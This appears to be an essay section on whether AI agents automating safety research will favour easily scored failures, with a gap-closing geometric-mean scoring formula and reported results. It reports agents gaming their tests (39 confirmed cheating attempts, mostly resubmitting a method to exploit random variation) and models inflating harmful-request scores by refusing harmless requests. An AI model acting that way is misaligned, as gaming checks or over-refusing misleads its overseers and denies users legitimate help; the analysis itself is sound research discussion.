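If agents work best on tasks that a program can score, automated safety research may concentrate on the failures that are easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests partly because a score makes them safer to automate. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that automated researchers can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets their errors through on tasks that people can't supervise well, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

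Two of the obstacles Chen and colleagues describe strengthen the concern. A new or rare failure has no test yet, so agents have no test result to improve, even if the failure could become dangerous in a more capable model. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Capabilities work gets quicker feedback, so safety work could fall behind even while it progresses.

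A rough calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose safety research and capability research each take 200 days of work, and agents do the measurable parts ten times as fast but can't help with the rest. If half of the safety work is measurable, it will take 110 days, which is less than twice as fast. If 90% of the capability work is measurable, it will take 38 days, which is more than five times as fast. The real shares are unknown, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

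There is also a risk that agents improve the measurement without improving the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues designed their score to make this harder. For each test, they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, then combined the shares with a geometric mean:

```
share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
total        = (share 1 × share 2 × ... × share k)^(1/k)
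```

A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 40% but an overall score of zero, while a method that closes 30% on each scores 30%. An agent therefore gains nothing by improving only on the easiest tests.

When the agents had only one test to improve, the results were poor. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed 2% of the gap on a second test and widened the gap by 12% on a third. A model can also score better on tests of harmful requests by refusing more of everything. On one such test, methods that closed 80% of the gap failed a separate check because the model refused too many harmless requests. Methods that passed the check closed 29%.

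With several tests, the improvements carried over better to other measures. For all ten behaviours, the top method also raised the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods usually did better than the untrained model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But a higher test score didn't always mean safer behaviour. In those conversations, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two behaviours, with four methods each, so it isn't clear at what point further gains on the tests stop making the model safer.

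The main reply to the concern is that failures that can be measured are still real problems. Progress on them is slow largely because researchers have to propose, run and check each experiment, so handing this work to agents would leave people more time for questions that can't be scored. In an early sign that this could be useful in practice, Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model.

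Another reply is that more questions can be made measurable. Kirgis and colleagues list an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which agents improved the training of a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a more capable AI, which turns a hard question into one that can be scored. Chen and colleagues propose tools that would predict new failures or build a test for a failure from a few examples of it. These ideas seem useful, but each moves the difficult judgement to the design of the test. If the stand-in differs from the real problem in an important way, agents will make rapid progress on the stand-in rather than on the real problem.

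Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might give it a better score. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

AI companies can also have people choose the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* describes as a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that "people still set our research priorities". This partly addresses the concern, because people can assign agents a problem that has no convenient score. But it doesn't determine how an agent works on that problem. In the NeurIPS experiment, people chose the questions, but the agents picked experiments that were too weak to answer them.
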